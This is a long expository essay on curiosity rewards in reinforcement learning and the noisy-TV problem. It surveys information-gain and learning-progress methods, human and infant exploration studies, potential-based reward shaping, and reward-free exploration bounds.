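Most rewards for information score each step separately. If an agent plans a route that passes the same uncertain junction five times, the reward counts the junction five times, although the agent would learn little from the later visits. *CIG* proposes a method called Conditional Information Gain to correct for this. It starts from the exact rule that the information in a whole route is the sum of what each step adds to the steps before it.

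The agent plans by imagining routes of 15 steps inside its world model, and five small networks predict each next state. The reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t=\log\Big(K_{tt}+\sigma^2 d-\mathbf{k}_{<t}^{\top}\tilde K_{<t}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_{<t}\Big)$$

The first term, $K_{tt}$, is the disagreement between the five networks. The second is the estimated noise, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ features. The third is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps on the route already account for. It is computed from $\mathbf{k}_{<t}$, which measures how similar the disagreement at step $t$ is to the disagreement at each earlier step, and $\tilde K_{<t}$, which contains the same comparisons among the earlier steps, plus noise.

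Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 1 and the noise term is 0.1. If the steps concern unrelated gaps in the model's knowledge, the reward for the second is $\log 1.1\approx 0.10$. If the second step repeats the first, the last term subtracts about 0.91 inside the logarithm, and the reward drops to $\log 0.19\approx -1.66$.

Despite its name, the reward is only loosely related to information gain. Finding out which of five networks is right can yield at most $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits, and a single step may yield all of them. The researchers therefore simplified the comparison between steps so that later steps could still earn a reward. They acknowledge that the result is no longer a formal bound on the information gained.

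The method was tested without extrinsic reward on twelve tasks, five of which had action-triggered noise. In two of the grid worlds, the otherwise useless "drop" action randomly recoloured the floor. In a third, it recoloured an orb. A simulated four-legged robot could use one of its controls to recolour the walls of its maze, and a robot arm changed colours whenever it pressed the middle button of a puzzle.

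On the three noisy grid worlds, RND, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and three other methods almost never solved the task. Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore, an earlier method that rewards ensemble disagreement along imagined routes, kept solving it throughout training, and Conditional Information Gain did so more often. In the noisy robot maze, Conditional Information Gain kept nearly all of its coverage. On a task picked at random from all twelve, it had a better than 79% chance of beating any given rival. But APT solved the noise-free ObstructedMaze about twice as often, and a combination of two older bonuses did better on the noisy puzzle, which the researchers cannot explain.

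The ensemble, which Plan2Explore also uses, provides the protection from noise. The new term mainly keeps the agent from repeating itself. *CIG* describes ensembles as immune to such distractors "by construction", but random photographs trapped an agent that used an ensemble in *Super Mario Bros.* A recoloured floor leaves most of the picture intact, so the networks' predictions of what comes next may converge more easily.

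### Ideal agents that seek knowledge

These methods are all approximations. Theorists have separately studied what an agent with unlimited computing power would do if its only goal were to learn. Orseau (2011) defined such an agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* and proved that it eventually explores its world optimally.

The proof covered only worlds without randomness. In an interview by the AI safety institute MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained that the agent may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". The agent's reward was a form of surprisal, so it had the same flaw as a prediction-error reward, even if the agent reasoned perfectly.

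Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced this reward with information gain. Their agent starts with a list of candidate environments $\nu$, each with a weight $w_\nu$ for how plausible it is. Let $\xi$ be the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. The expected information gain, as *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives it, is then

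$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}]=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

If an agent assigns half its probability to environments where a door hides a corridor and half to environments where it hides a wall, opening the door yields an information gain of one bit. Watching static yields none if all the candidate environments give the same odds for the next frame, because each candidate's prediction then matches the average prediction.

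Orseau and colleagues prove that this agent does not count noise as information. It also learns what would happen if it took actions it never takes, and it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, presumably because it could learn little more there. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, compares agents in a small grid world with a source of noise next to the starting square. Two agents with surprisal-like rewards stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

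The total reward can also have a limit. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely environments has 10 bits of uncertainty, so it can expect to gain at most 10 bits over its lifetime, whatever it observes. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses the general form of this argument to prove that its agent's expected gain goes to zero if the initial uncertainty is finite. There is no such limit when an agent is learning the bias of a coin from a continuous range of possible values, but the agent can expect to learn less and less from each flip.

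These guarantees depend on the list of candidates. For them to hold in any world that a computer could simulate, the agent would need to consider every program. It could then recognise the pattern in a pseudo-random generator's output, whereas an ordinary network would treat that output as noise. The standard way to weigh all programs is Solomonoff's prior, which gives a program of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$.

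No computer can calculate this prior exactly. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) includes a short proof. If a program could calculate the prior, another program could use it to write a sequence of zeros and ones, always choosing the digit that is less likely under the prior. The prior's probability for this sequence would at least halve with every digit and so approach zero. But the program that writes the sequence has a fixed positive weight in the prior, and the sequence's probability can never fall below that weight, so it cannot approach zero.

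Leike and Hutter show that if the agent has a finite lifetime, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on a nearly optimal policy for seeking information. However, nobody can tell when it has settled. The noisy-TV problem therefore has a solution in theory, but a practical agent has to use a shorter list of candidates or a rougher measure of what it has learned.

### Noisy differences, first tastes and relearning

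Learning progress takes little computation to measure, but it is often a small difference between two noisy numbers. Suppose the noise in an outcome is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the model's average squared error has recently fallen by 0.05. The difference between two individual squared errors varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2, which is 40 times the progress. If the agent compares averages of $n$ squared errors, this shrinks to $2/\sqrt n$, so each average needs 1,600 errors to reduce the chance variation to the size of the progress. Averaging fewer errors makes the agent respond to chance variation, but averaging more makes it slower to detect that progress has stopped.

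Chance variation does less harm if the agent keeps negative progress values, because overestimates and underestimates then cancel over many rewards. Replacing negative values with zero would remove this protection. With averages of 100 errors, the agent would then earn about 0.08 per comparison from pure static and only about 0.11 from the real progress of 0.05.

An agent also has no record of its errors in a place it has never visited, so it has no progress to reward there, and something else must lead it to make the first visit. LPM gives no reward until its queue of errors is full. Later, if the error model predicts that errors in a new room will be as low as in familiar ones, the first visit could earn a negative reward. This does not always deter the agent, since Hou and colleagues saw the reward jump when theirs reached a new part of *Montezuma's Revenge*, perhaps because the world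 model improves quickly there. Expected information gain and ensemble disagreement have an advantage here because the agent can calculate both before it acts.

Subjects that take a long time to learn cause a similar problem, as they do for Curiosity-Critic. The agent earns no progress reward until the error starts to fall, and it will probably leave long before then.

Finally, a network can forget. Suppose that training in room B raises the model's error in room A from 1 to 4, and that training in room A does the same to the error in room B. An agent that goes back and forth earns 3 for relearning each room, or 6 per round trip, indefinitely. Nothing is subtracted for the rise in error because it happens while the agent is in the other room. Bhaskara and Wang's full sum over all past transitions would subtract the rise, but their practical reward uses only the current transition and would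 also reward the agent for returning.

If the model has forgotten room A, the agent does need to return to it, but the agent would get the most reward from whatever its model forgets fastest. An ideal Bayesian agent doesn't have this problem, because its beliefs reflect everything it has observed. VIME's network trains on a pool of recent transitions that drops the oldest ones, so the network may forget what it learned from them. Relearning it would then count as new information.

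## What people do when part of the world is random

Researchers have long believed that people quickly lose interest in a noisy television. If they are right, a curiosity formula that keeps an agent watching one is probably missing something essential. Psychologists have begun to test this belief by letting people choose between learnable and random material, then checking which formula best predicts their choices.

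### Fifty pictures in random order

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested people on a version of the television with a remote control. Participants saw a picture with three grey disks below it, and clicking on a disk brought up another picture. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, so someone who knew the way needed at most six clicks. At the fourth picture, one disk led to a picture drawn at random from a set of 50. From there, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two brought up another random picture from the set.

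Participants had to find a goal five times. The researchers told them there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but set up the task so that each person would almost always reach the same one. People who kept finding the 2-franc goal therefore had a reason to look for a better one, unlike those who kept finding the 4-franc goal. The analysis covers 57 participants: 21 with the 2-franc goal, 19 with the 3-franc goal and 17 with the 4-franc goal.

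People took longer to return to the known goal when it was worth less, and they spent more of that time among the random pictures. Both measures correlated with the goal's value at about −0.5. In the 2-franc group, the searches got no shorter between the second and the fifth. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random pictures, although they had already found the best goal.

Getting lost does not seem to explain this. Each link of the path appeared in at least three quarters of the maps that participants drew afterwards, and 30 of the 57 participants drew the whole path correctly.

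It is less clear that the 2-franc group was captured the way an agent is. The researchers had told these people that better goals existed, and a large region full of unfamiliar pictures is a sensible place to look for one. Even someone who knew there were 50 pictures would need about 225 random draws, on average, to see them all. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that it was rational to keep searching, but they object that people did too much of it in the random region.

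The 4-franc group is a better test, but the analysis may have left out its clearest cases of capture. The researchers excluded four participants who had made more than three times their group's average number of clicks, which they considered a sign of inattention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, and they may have been absorbed in the random pictures.

Exploring in this task also took time but cost no money. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* (2025) describes a simpler experiment by Gershman and Niv in which exploring did cost money. Participants could choose a familiar option that paid out half the time or a new one that paid out only 20% of the time. They chose the new one in more than 40% of trials, although their earlier experience favoured the familiar one.

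### Which reward fits the clicks

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four learning algorithms to the clicks. All four learned from the money, and three also received an intrinsic reward, one for novelty, one for surprisal and one for information gain. The researchers set each algorithm's parameters on two thirds of the participants and tested its predictions on the rest. In all three groups, the novelty algorithm best accounted for most participants' clicks, and the information-gain algorithm came second. The novelty algorithm predicted the next click correctly more than 40% of the time in the first search and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing.

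The result depends on the novelty reward, which the researchers defined as the negative logarithm of a picture's share of all visits so far. Suppose someone spends half their visits on the 50 random pictures and half on the eight others. Each random picture gets 1% of visits and has a novelty of 6.6 bits, while each of the others gets 6.25% and has a novelty of 4 bits. These numbers are the same after 100 clicks and after 10,000, so the random region never loses its advantage.

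By contrast, a count bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ keeps shrinking, so the money should gradually outweigh it. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for any measure of how rare a state is, but none of their four algorithms used a bonus that fades in this way. Their evidence therefore favours a persistent reward over a fading one, but it is less clear that the persistent reward has to be novelty.

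*Unveiling the complexity of learning and decision-making* (Lin, 2024) includes an earlier version of the study, titled "The curse of optimism". That version describes simulated agents that ignored the money after the first search and pursued only their intrinsic reward. With each search, agents seeking information gain spent less time in the random region, while those seeking novelty or surprisal spent more. By the fifth search, over half of the agents seeking surprisal were still stuck there after 3,000 actions. The 2-franc group's steady searches match neither pattern, and the fitted algorithm can reproduce them only by balancing novelty against money.

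Even then, the simulated agents got stuck more often than people did. With parameters fitted to the human data, about 16% of the novelty seekers took more than 3,000 actions in at least one search, while only two of the 63 people who started the experiment failed to finish it. Lin's model was an earlier version of the published one, so the gap may have narrowed since. Still, the gap suggests that people have some way of getting unstuck that the novelty reward does not describe.

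In a preprint of the study, *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration* (2022), Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest that people might rely on novelty anyway because it only requires a record of how often each picture has appeared, while information gain also requires a model of how the pictures are connected. Novelty takes little mental effort to track, which may make up for some of the distraction it causes.

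### Monsters without a rule

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can recognise an activity that nobody could learn. Their 382 online participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked and immediately found out whether they were right. There were four families of monsters. In the easiest, one visible feature determined the food. The second family also had an irrelevant feature, in the third the food depended on two features together, and in the fourth it was random.

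After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, participants made 250 more and chose the family each time. The researchers asked 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and announced a test. They told the other 186 to choose whatever they liked. The two groups divided their guesses as follows:

| | One feature | One feature and a distractor | Two features | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
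| Told to learn | 20.6% | 19.3% | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| Free to choose | 33.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% | 23.4% |

The people who were trying to learn therefore spent about 92 of their 250 guesses on the family with nothing to learn. They still learned more overall, with 88 of them mastering all three learnable families, compared with 52 in the free group. The instructions probably contributed to the wasted guesses, because asking people to learn about all four families and then testing them on each implies that each has a rule. The free group had less reason to expect a rule in every family and chose the random one about as often as chance would predict.

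Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of each family as a weighted sum:

$$U=w_{\mathrm{PC}}\times\text{success rate}+w_{\mathrm{LP}}\times\text{learning progress}$$

The success rate covers a person's last 15 guesses on that family. Learning progress is the change in success rate between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the free group.

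This is evidence that learning progress matters, but the effect is modest. Based on the published fit, the full model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 38%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The average weight on learning progress, on a normalised scale, was 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of more than 0.6. So the weight must have been negative for many people, meaning they tended to leave a family when they were improving at it.

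The average weight on success rate depended on the instructions. It was 0.26 in the free group, who preferred families where they did well, and −0.23 in the group told to learn, who preferred families where they did badly. A preference for failure leads people to noise as well as to difficult material, as a prediction-error reward does with an agent.

Ten and colleagues argue that tracking learning progress helps people avoid being distracted by noise. Among those whose choices mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low success rates. But the researchers sorted people into these groups by their choices, so someone who left the fourth family after working out that it had no rule could end up in the learning-progress group without having tracked progress.

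The measure is also noisy. If the 15 guesses are split roughly in half to measure progress, luck alone gives the result for the random family a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. The formula for progress is disputed, and Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that a learner should respond to the size of the change, whether performance is rising or falling. With so few guesses, though, the random family would show an average "progress" of about 20 points indefinitely, and people who followed this formula would be drawn to it.

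### What infants stop watching

Infants are useful to study because nobody can instruct them. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven to eight months a screen that repeatedly rose to reveal a box. The box either held an object, such as a toy truck, or was empty. The researchers varied the probability that it held the object from 0 to 1 between sequences. Each sequence continued until the infant looked away for one second. A second experiment with 30 infants used three boxes with a different object in each.

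The researchers calculated the surprisal of every event for an ideal learner that started with no preference between the outcomes and counted what it saw. After the truck has appeared four times in a row, this learner gives it a 5/6 probability of appearing again. Another appearance has a surprisal of 0.26 bits, and an empty box has a surprisal of 2.6 bits. Infants were most likely to look away from events with very low or very high surprisal, and least likely at about 1.25 bits in the single-box experiment.

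The effect in that experiment was small. An event two standard deviations from the average surprisal raised the chance of looking away by about 23%, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). In the three-box experiment, an analysis that accounted for the order of events gave roughly a fourfold increase. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (2026) extends the pattern to monkeys.

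The curve does not show that infants avoid noise, although Kidd and colleagues interpret it as a way to avoid wasting attention on what is already known or cannot be known. A box is least predictable when the truck appears at random half the time. Each event then has a surprisal of about 1 bit, close to the level that held infants' attention best, so an infant who followed the curve would watch repeated coin tosses for a long time. The very surprising events are rare events in predictable boxes.

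People's preferences change as they learn, so a fixed preference for 1.25 bits would not be enough to explain what they attend to. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* (2022) describes how attention moves from simpler to more complicated patterns. Learning progress could explain this shift.

### One formula or a changing mixture

Capture by noise therefore does not show that an agent lacks curiosity, unless we say the same of many people. But the people who spent the most time with the noise had been given a reason to think there was something to find, either a better goal or a hidden rule, whereas an agent rewarded for prediction error can be captured without such a reason.

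People also leave the noise, and no single formula in these experiments explains when. Several studies found more than one influence. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) found that adults stayed with an activity longer while they were making progress, and chose the next one partly for expected progress and partly for how new it looked. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found the same two influences in 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game.

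The weights in the mixture also change with the situation. In the monster game, instructions reversed the average weight on success. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people approach uncertain options up to a point but avoid them when overall uncertainty is very high. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, used a task similar to the later one with random pictures, but without a random region, and found that novelty best explained how people searched for a goal. They added that seeking uncertainty might have been more reasonable if they had asked people for an accurate map instead.

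A mixture with enough adjustable weights can fit almost any behaviour, so it explains little unless something predicts the weights. Dubey and Griffiths (2019) propose such a principle in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*. They suggest that people are curious about whatever would most increase the usefulness of their knowledge. This aim can produce a preference for high uncertainty when everything is equally likely to come up again, because the most useful thing to study is then what people know least about. It can also produce a preference for moderate uncertainty when familiar things are more likely to come up again, because it is then better to study something already partly known. This may be the best candidate for a single formula, but applying it requires a difficult estimate of what knowledge will be needed later.

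### From choices to values

A model comparison ranks only the models it includes. Modirshanechi and colleagues checked that their method could identify the right algorithm when one of the four had generated the data. This check cannot detect whether all four are wrong, and none of them combined novelty with information gain. The three algorithms with an intrinsic reward each had 27 adjustable parameters, and the researchers describe them as tools for summarising data rather than established accounts of how people think. They also let the weights on novelty and money differ between the three groups. The raw clicks show the effect of hope on behaviour, but the model does not explain it.

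An average fit can also hide differences between people, as *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) points out. If half the participants sought novelty and the other half sought information, a single set of weights might not describe any of them.

The larger problem is that choices do not reveal why people make them. Someone who keeps clicking through random pictures may enjoy new pictures, still hope for 4 francs, or suspect a hidden pattern. An algorithm with a novelty reward can fit the choices equally well in all three cases, even though only the first involves a taste for novelty and the other two involve beliefs about the task.

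The click may not reflect a preference. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* (2025) separated how new an option looked from how uncertain children were about it. A new appearance alone made young children explore more, presumably because it caught their attention automatically. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their participants to people who scroll through videos for hours when they have other things to do. Some of those people would say they wish they had stopped, but a fitted novelty reward would be just as high for them as for people who were glad to have watched. An experimenter could begin to tell these two groups apart by seeing which participants press a button that permanently removes the random region.

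## Whether a curiosity reward can say what is worth learning

Most videos that people regret watching show something new that they can understand and remember. They regret the time because none of it was useful. Similarly, an artificial agent that ignored noise perfectly could still spend all its time learning things that are not useful.

### A telephone directory and an endless screen

Suppose a perfect filter removes everything random from an agent's intrinsic reward, so that the agent is rewarded only for what it can learn. In room 1 of the nine-room maze, the agent finds a telephone directory with a million entries. The seven-digit numbers follow no pattern, but they are not noise, because they stay the same each time the agent looks. Reading a number for the first time gives $\log_2 10^7\approx 23$ bits of information, while finding out which of the other eight rooms contains the exit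 gives only 3 bits. At one entry per step, the directory can occupy an agent seeking information gain for a million steps without helping it find the exit.

Suppose room 1 also contains a screen with a button that steps through an endless series of pictures, always in the same order, and the agent can go back to any of them. As with Schmidhuber's red boxes, the agent can learn each picture, but there is always another, and most of the curiosity rewards described so far would reward the agent for moving on to it. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, call a television with unlimited useless channels the "infinite TV problem". They point out that an agent with random network distillation (RND) could stay in front of such a screen forever, and that information gain can distract an agent wherever there are many irrelevant things to learn.

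An ideal Bayesian agent with finite initial uncertainty would eventually lose interest, but this helps little in practice because there is so much to learn. The directory alone contains 23 million bits, and a real building contains far more, including the position of every scratch on the floor. The RND agent that Bastankhah and colleagues tested in a maze without noise similarly explored levels unrelated to its goal.

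### From repeated failures to a general claim

These cases suggest an argument that nobody can write down what is worth learning as a curiosity reward:

1. Every curiosity reward measures a stand-in for valuable knowledge, such as surprise, rarity or information.
2. A strong optimiser finds the situations where the stand-in is plentiful and the knowledge is worthless, and it stays there because they pay best.
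3. Each repair moves this gap instead of closing it. Prediction error pays for a television with ten random channels. Exact visit counts soon stop paying for the ten channels but still pay for static. Information gain soon stops paying for static but pays for the directory.
4. Therefore, no formula will say what is worth learning.

The replies to this argument dispute different steps, and each relies on the designer to supply something the agent cannot get from its own experience.

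### What a piece of knowledge adds to the return

One reply is to reject step 1. On this view, once the designer has specified the agent's goals, the value of knowledge is the extra return it makes possible, so no stand-in for that value is needed.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food plant in the area, but one time in ten there is a better plant nearby. To use simpler numbers than theirs, suppose the weed on which the caterpillar hatched gives 1 unit of food per step. A neighbouring bush gives 2 units per step in one case out of ten and nothing otherwise, and the caterpillar can find out by spending one step there. With $n$ steps left, staying on the weed earns $n$. Trying the bush and then choosing the better plant earns, on average,

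$$0.1\times 2n+0.9\times(n-1)=1.1n-0.9$$

The trial gives the caterpillar 0.47 bits of information no matter how many steps are left. With 100 steps left, the trial raises the expected food by 9.1 units, but with 5 steps left, it lowers the expected food by 0.4 units. Reading a telephone number would give the caterpillar 23 bits and leave it with one unit less food.

This calculation generalises to a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. The agent starts with a *prior*, which gives each possible environment a probability, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The state of the process consists of the agent's physical situation $s_t$ and its history $h_t$ of observations, actions and rewards. An agent that maximises the expected extrinsic return in this larger process needs no curiosity reward. It explores whenever exploring raises that return, because the return includes the rewards it expects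 to gain by using what it learns.

Lidayan and colleagues define the value of the information in a history as

$$V_I(s_t,h_t)=V^*(s_t,h_t)-V^*(s_t,h_0)$$

Here $V^*$ is the expected extrinsic return of the best policy, and $h_0$ is what the agent knew at the start. If nothing on the television can help the agent earn a higher return, watching it has zero value. Exploring an empty part of the maze has positive value, because the agent then has fewer places left to search.

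This definition mixes how useful the information is with whether the news is good. Suppose the caterpillar has 100 steps left and learns, without going there, that the bush is bare. Its expected food falls from 109.1 to 100, so the information has a value of −9.1, even though it saves the caterpillar a wasted trip. Averaged over both possible answers, the value is 0.9. For a Bayesian agent this average is never negative, so it is a better measure of what is worth finding out.

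### Paying for a rise in potential

Calculating the exact value of information is rarely feasible. According to Lidayan and colleagues, many common learning algorithms act as if their beliefs will never change, so they undervalue anything they might learn, and curiosity rewards are a way to compensate. They diagnose watching the television as *reward hacking*, in which an agent settles on behaviour that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the extrinsic reward. To prevent this, they restrict the form of the intrinsic reward:

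$$r_t^{i}=\gamma\,\phi(h_{t+1})-\phi(h_t)$$

The function $\phi$, called the *potential*, measures how desirable the agent's situation and accumulated knowledge are. The reward is the discount factor times the new potential, minus the old potential. Ng and colleagues studied this form in 1999 for potentials that depend only on the current state, and Lidayan and colleagues extended it to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history.

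Suppose the potential is 10 in front of the television and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma=0.99$. The agent earns 9.9 for arriving, loses 0.1 for every step it stays, and loses 10 when it leaves. With discounting, these amounts add up to exactly zero however long it stays. An ordinary bonus of 10 per step would be worth 1,000 to an agent that never left. The same cancellation works for any potential, because over $k$ steps all the terms in between disappear:

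$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r_t^{i}=\gamma^k\phi(h_k)-\phi(h_0)$$

If the potential is bounded, the first term on the right approaches zero as the run gets longer. The second term is the same for every policy, so the bonus does not change which policy is best.

Lidayan and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first concerns *meta-learning*, in which a system searches for a good learning algorithm by testing candidates on many environments. With a potential-based bonus, the best algorithm for the extrinsic reward plus the bonus is also the best for the extrinsic reward alone. In one test, each environment had two levers that paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the learning algorithm had ten pulls. When the system earned a bonus for pulls on whichever lever had paid out first, it settled on algorithms that stuck with the worse lever if that lever happened to pay out first. The system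 learned faster than without a bonus, and still found the best strategy, when the number of pulls on the first lever to pay out was used as the potential instead.

The second guarantee covers an ordinary agent learning in one environment, and it needs stronger conditions. The potential must have an upper limit and must never fall during training. After enough training, any policy that maximises the combined reward then comes within any chosen margin of the best possible extrinsic return. This is because two policies' total bonuses can differ only through the potential at the end of an episode, and this difference is negligible once the potential has almost stopped rising. The proof assumes all episodes have the same length.

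### Harmless in the end

To test this on the noisy-TV problem, Lidayan and colleagues built a row of eight squares with the start at one end and the reward at the other. A "watch TV" action moved the agent at random between the second and third squares. When they gave the prediction-error bonus a large enough weight, the agent reliably learned to watch TV and earned almost no extrinsic reward. They then replaced the bonus with two potentials, one for unfamiliar squares and one for the best accuracy the world model had reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. This agent found the reward faster than an agent without a bonus and did not get stuck.

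The test shows that the conversion removes the trap, but it is weaker evidence of how well the new bonus guides exploration, because Lidayan and colleagues set the potential for unfamiliar squares by hand. The potential was 0 at the start, 1 on the next three squares and 3 on the last four, so it led the agent towards the reward.

Their Mountain Car experiment shows more clearly that a harmless potential may not be useful. The car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. When it was rewarded for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it avoided the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as a potential removed the incentive to avoid the goal but did not help the car learn. A third version, based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, was also harmless and helped the car reach the goal sooner. Lidayan and colleagues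 consider such potentials straightforward to design but acknowledge that designing them is "a manual process".

The designer cannot rely on the theorems for this, because even a potential that is always zero satisfies them. An agent can also waste a great deal of time when their conditions hold. Suppose the potential is the number of directory entries that the agent has read. This potential never falls and has an upper limit of one million, so it meets the conditions of the second guarantee. If each episode lasts 100 steps, reading one entry per step adds $0.99^{100}\times 100\approx 37$ to the return of an episode, while the exit adds at most 1. The agent could therefore read for 10,000 episodes before it ran out of entries and turned to the exit.

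There is no limit to the number of pictures the agent can see on the endless screen, so the guarantee does not apply. The designer could cap the count at 1,000 pictures, but would have to know that 1,000 is enough. If the same cap also covered new rooms, the agent might reach it by watching the screen and then get no bonus for exploring the maze.

This reply shows that "worth learning" can have an exact definition. Under that definition, the directory is worth nothing to an agent that only needs the exit. But the definition requires an extrinsic reward and a prior over environments. If the prior gives even a small probability to the exit needing a code printed in the directory, reading the directory may be worthwhile. If there is no extrinsic reward, as in Schmidhuber's purely self-motivated case, every return is zero and so is the value of all knowledge.

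### Preparing for any goal

A second reply is that when the designer does not know the goal during exploration, the agent can prepare for every possible goal. This is an objection to step 2, because an optimiser cannot waste time on worthless knowledge if any knowledge might be needed for some future goal.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a precise problem with two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes without receiving any reward and records what happens. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must find a nearly optimal policy from its records alone. The guarantee has to hold for any reward function, even one that an adversary chooses after seeing the records. Their method works as follows:

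1. For each state and each time step, the agent pretends that reaching this state at this time is the only goal. A standard learning algorithm finds policies that reach it as often as possible.
2. The agent picks at random from all these policies, runs them and records every transition.
3. It estimates the probability of each transition by counting.
4. When it receives a reward function, it plans with these estimates.

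Some states are so hard to reach that no policy could collect enough data on them. Jin and colleagues show that the agent can ignore a state if even the best policy for reaching it almost never succeeds, because such a state adds almost nothing to any policy's expected return.

Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $\epsilon$ the shortfall in return that the designer will accept. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the number of episodes needed is:

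| | Episodes |
|---|---|
| One reward function, known in advance | $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Any reward function, lower limit for every method | $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Any reward function, Jin and colleagues' method | $S^2AH^5/\epsilon^2$ |

Preparing for every goal therefore takes about $S$ times as much data as learning for one. If a maze has twice as many states, the data needed doubles for a known goal and quadruples for an unknown one.

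The extra factor arises because an agent with an unknown goal needs to know the probability of each possible next state for every action, while an agent with a known goal needs only one number per action, the average value of the states it leads to. Suppose two actions each lead to one of 1,000 end states, with probabilities that all differ slightly from one in a thousand. If the reward later turns out to lie on some arbitrary half of those states, the better action is the one that reaches that half slightly more often. To be ready for any such half, the agent needs good estimates of all 1,000 probabilities for both actions. The proof of the lower limit repeats a similar construction at many states.

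Jin and colleagues answer the claim that curiosity needs a goal by specifying what to explore without one and proving that this exploration is sufficient. However, their agent does not distinguish useful knowledge from useless knowledge. If every directory entry is a separate state, the agent has to learn how to reach all million of them, in case a later goal requires one. The screen of 200 black-and-white pixels has about $10^{60}$ states, so the $S^2$ factor in the bound is more than $10^{120}$. The bound does not apply to the endless screen, which has infinitely many states.

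The reply therefore depends on a manageable list of states. A designer who lists rooms but not pages has already decided that no future goal will depend on the directory. Later work shortens the list by describing states with $d$ features. According to *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020), one such method needs on the order of $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes, apart from a logarithmic factor, so this number depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. But the designer has to supply features that capture every difference that could matter. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) also uses a bonus for the agent's uncertainty to guide exploration, so a curiosity reward is again part of the method. Its purpose is well defined here because the features determine which uncertainty counts.

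A designer could also prepare the agent for a short list of likely goals. Jin and colleagues leave open whether this would take much less exploration than preparing for every goal, since their lower bound on exploration applies only to methods that can handle all reward functions. If the designer assigns each goal a probability, this becomes the first reply, in which the agent explores whatever is most likely to raise its return.

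### A wrong formula or a missing input

The third reply accepts the first three steps and rejects the conclusion. The agent in front of the television did exactly what it was rewarded for doing. Its designers chose the wrong reward formula, but the failure of one formula, or of several, is no evidence that every possible formula is wrong.

This is a valid objection to generalising from examples, and the repairs have made progress, at least against static. But there is a stronger argument for the conclusion that does not rely on counting failures.

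Two designers could use the same maze and the same phone directory, with one rewarding the agent for reaching the exit and the other for dialling a plumber's number. Until the agent finds the designer's reward, its experience can be identical in both cases. A curiosity formula that depends only on this experience must then give the same curiosity reward for reading the directory. But the plumber's number is useful only for the second goal, so the formula must misjudge the value of reading it for at least one of the designers. A better formula based on the same experience would not help, because that experience does not reveal the designer's goal.

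Lidayan and colleagues prove a related result about all intrinsic rewards. If an intrinsic reward is not potential-based, then in some environment the best policy for the combined reward is not the best for the extrinsic reward. Suppose the bonus favours one action by an amount $\Delta$ more than any potential could explain. They construct an environment in which the other action earns $\Delta/2$ more extrinsic reward. The bonus outweighs this difference, so the agent chooses the worse action. A potential-based bonus avoids the problem only because it does not change which policy is best for the extrinsic reward.

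Step 4 therefore holds for formulas that use only the agent's experience, but not for formulas that also include a goal and a prior. It also concerns whether a formula is right in every environment, which a designer may not need. The proof uses an environment constructed to make one particular bonus fail. In games whose designers placed new things along the path to a high score, even plain prediction error worked fairly well. A bonus can be a good enough stand-in for what is worth learning in a known range of environments, but someone has to choose that range and check that the bonus works there.

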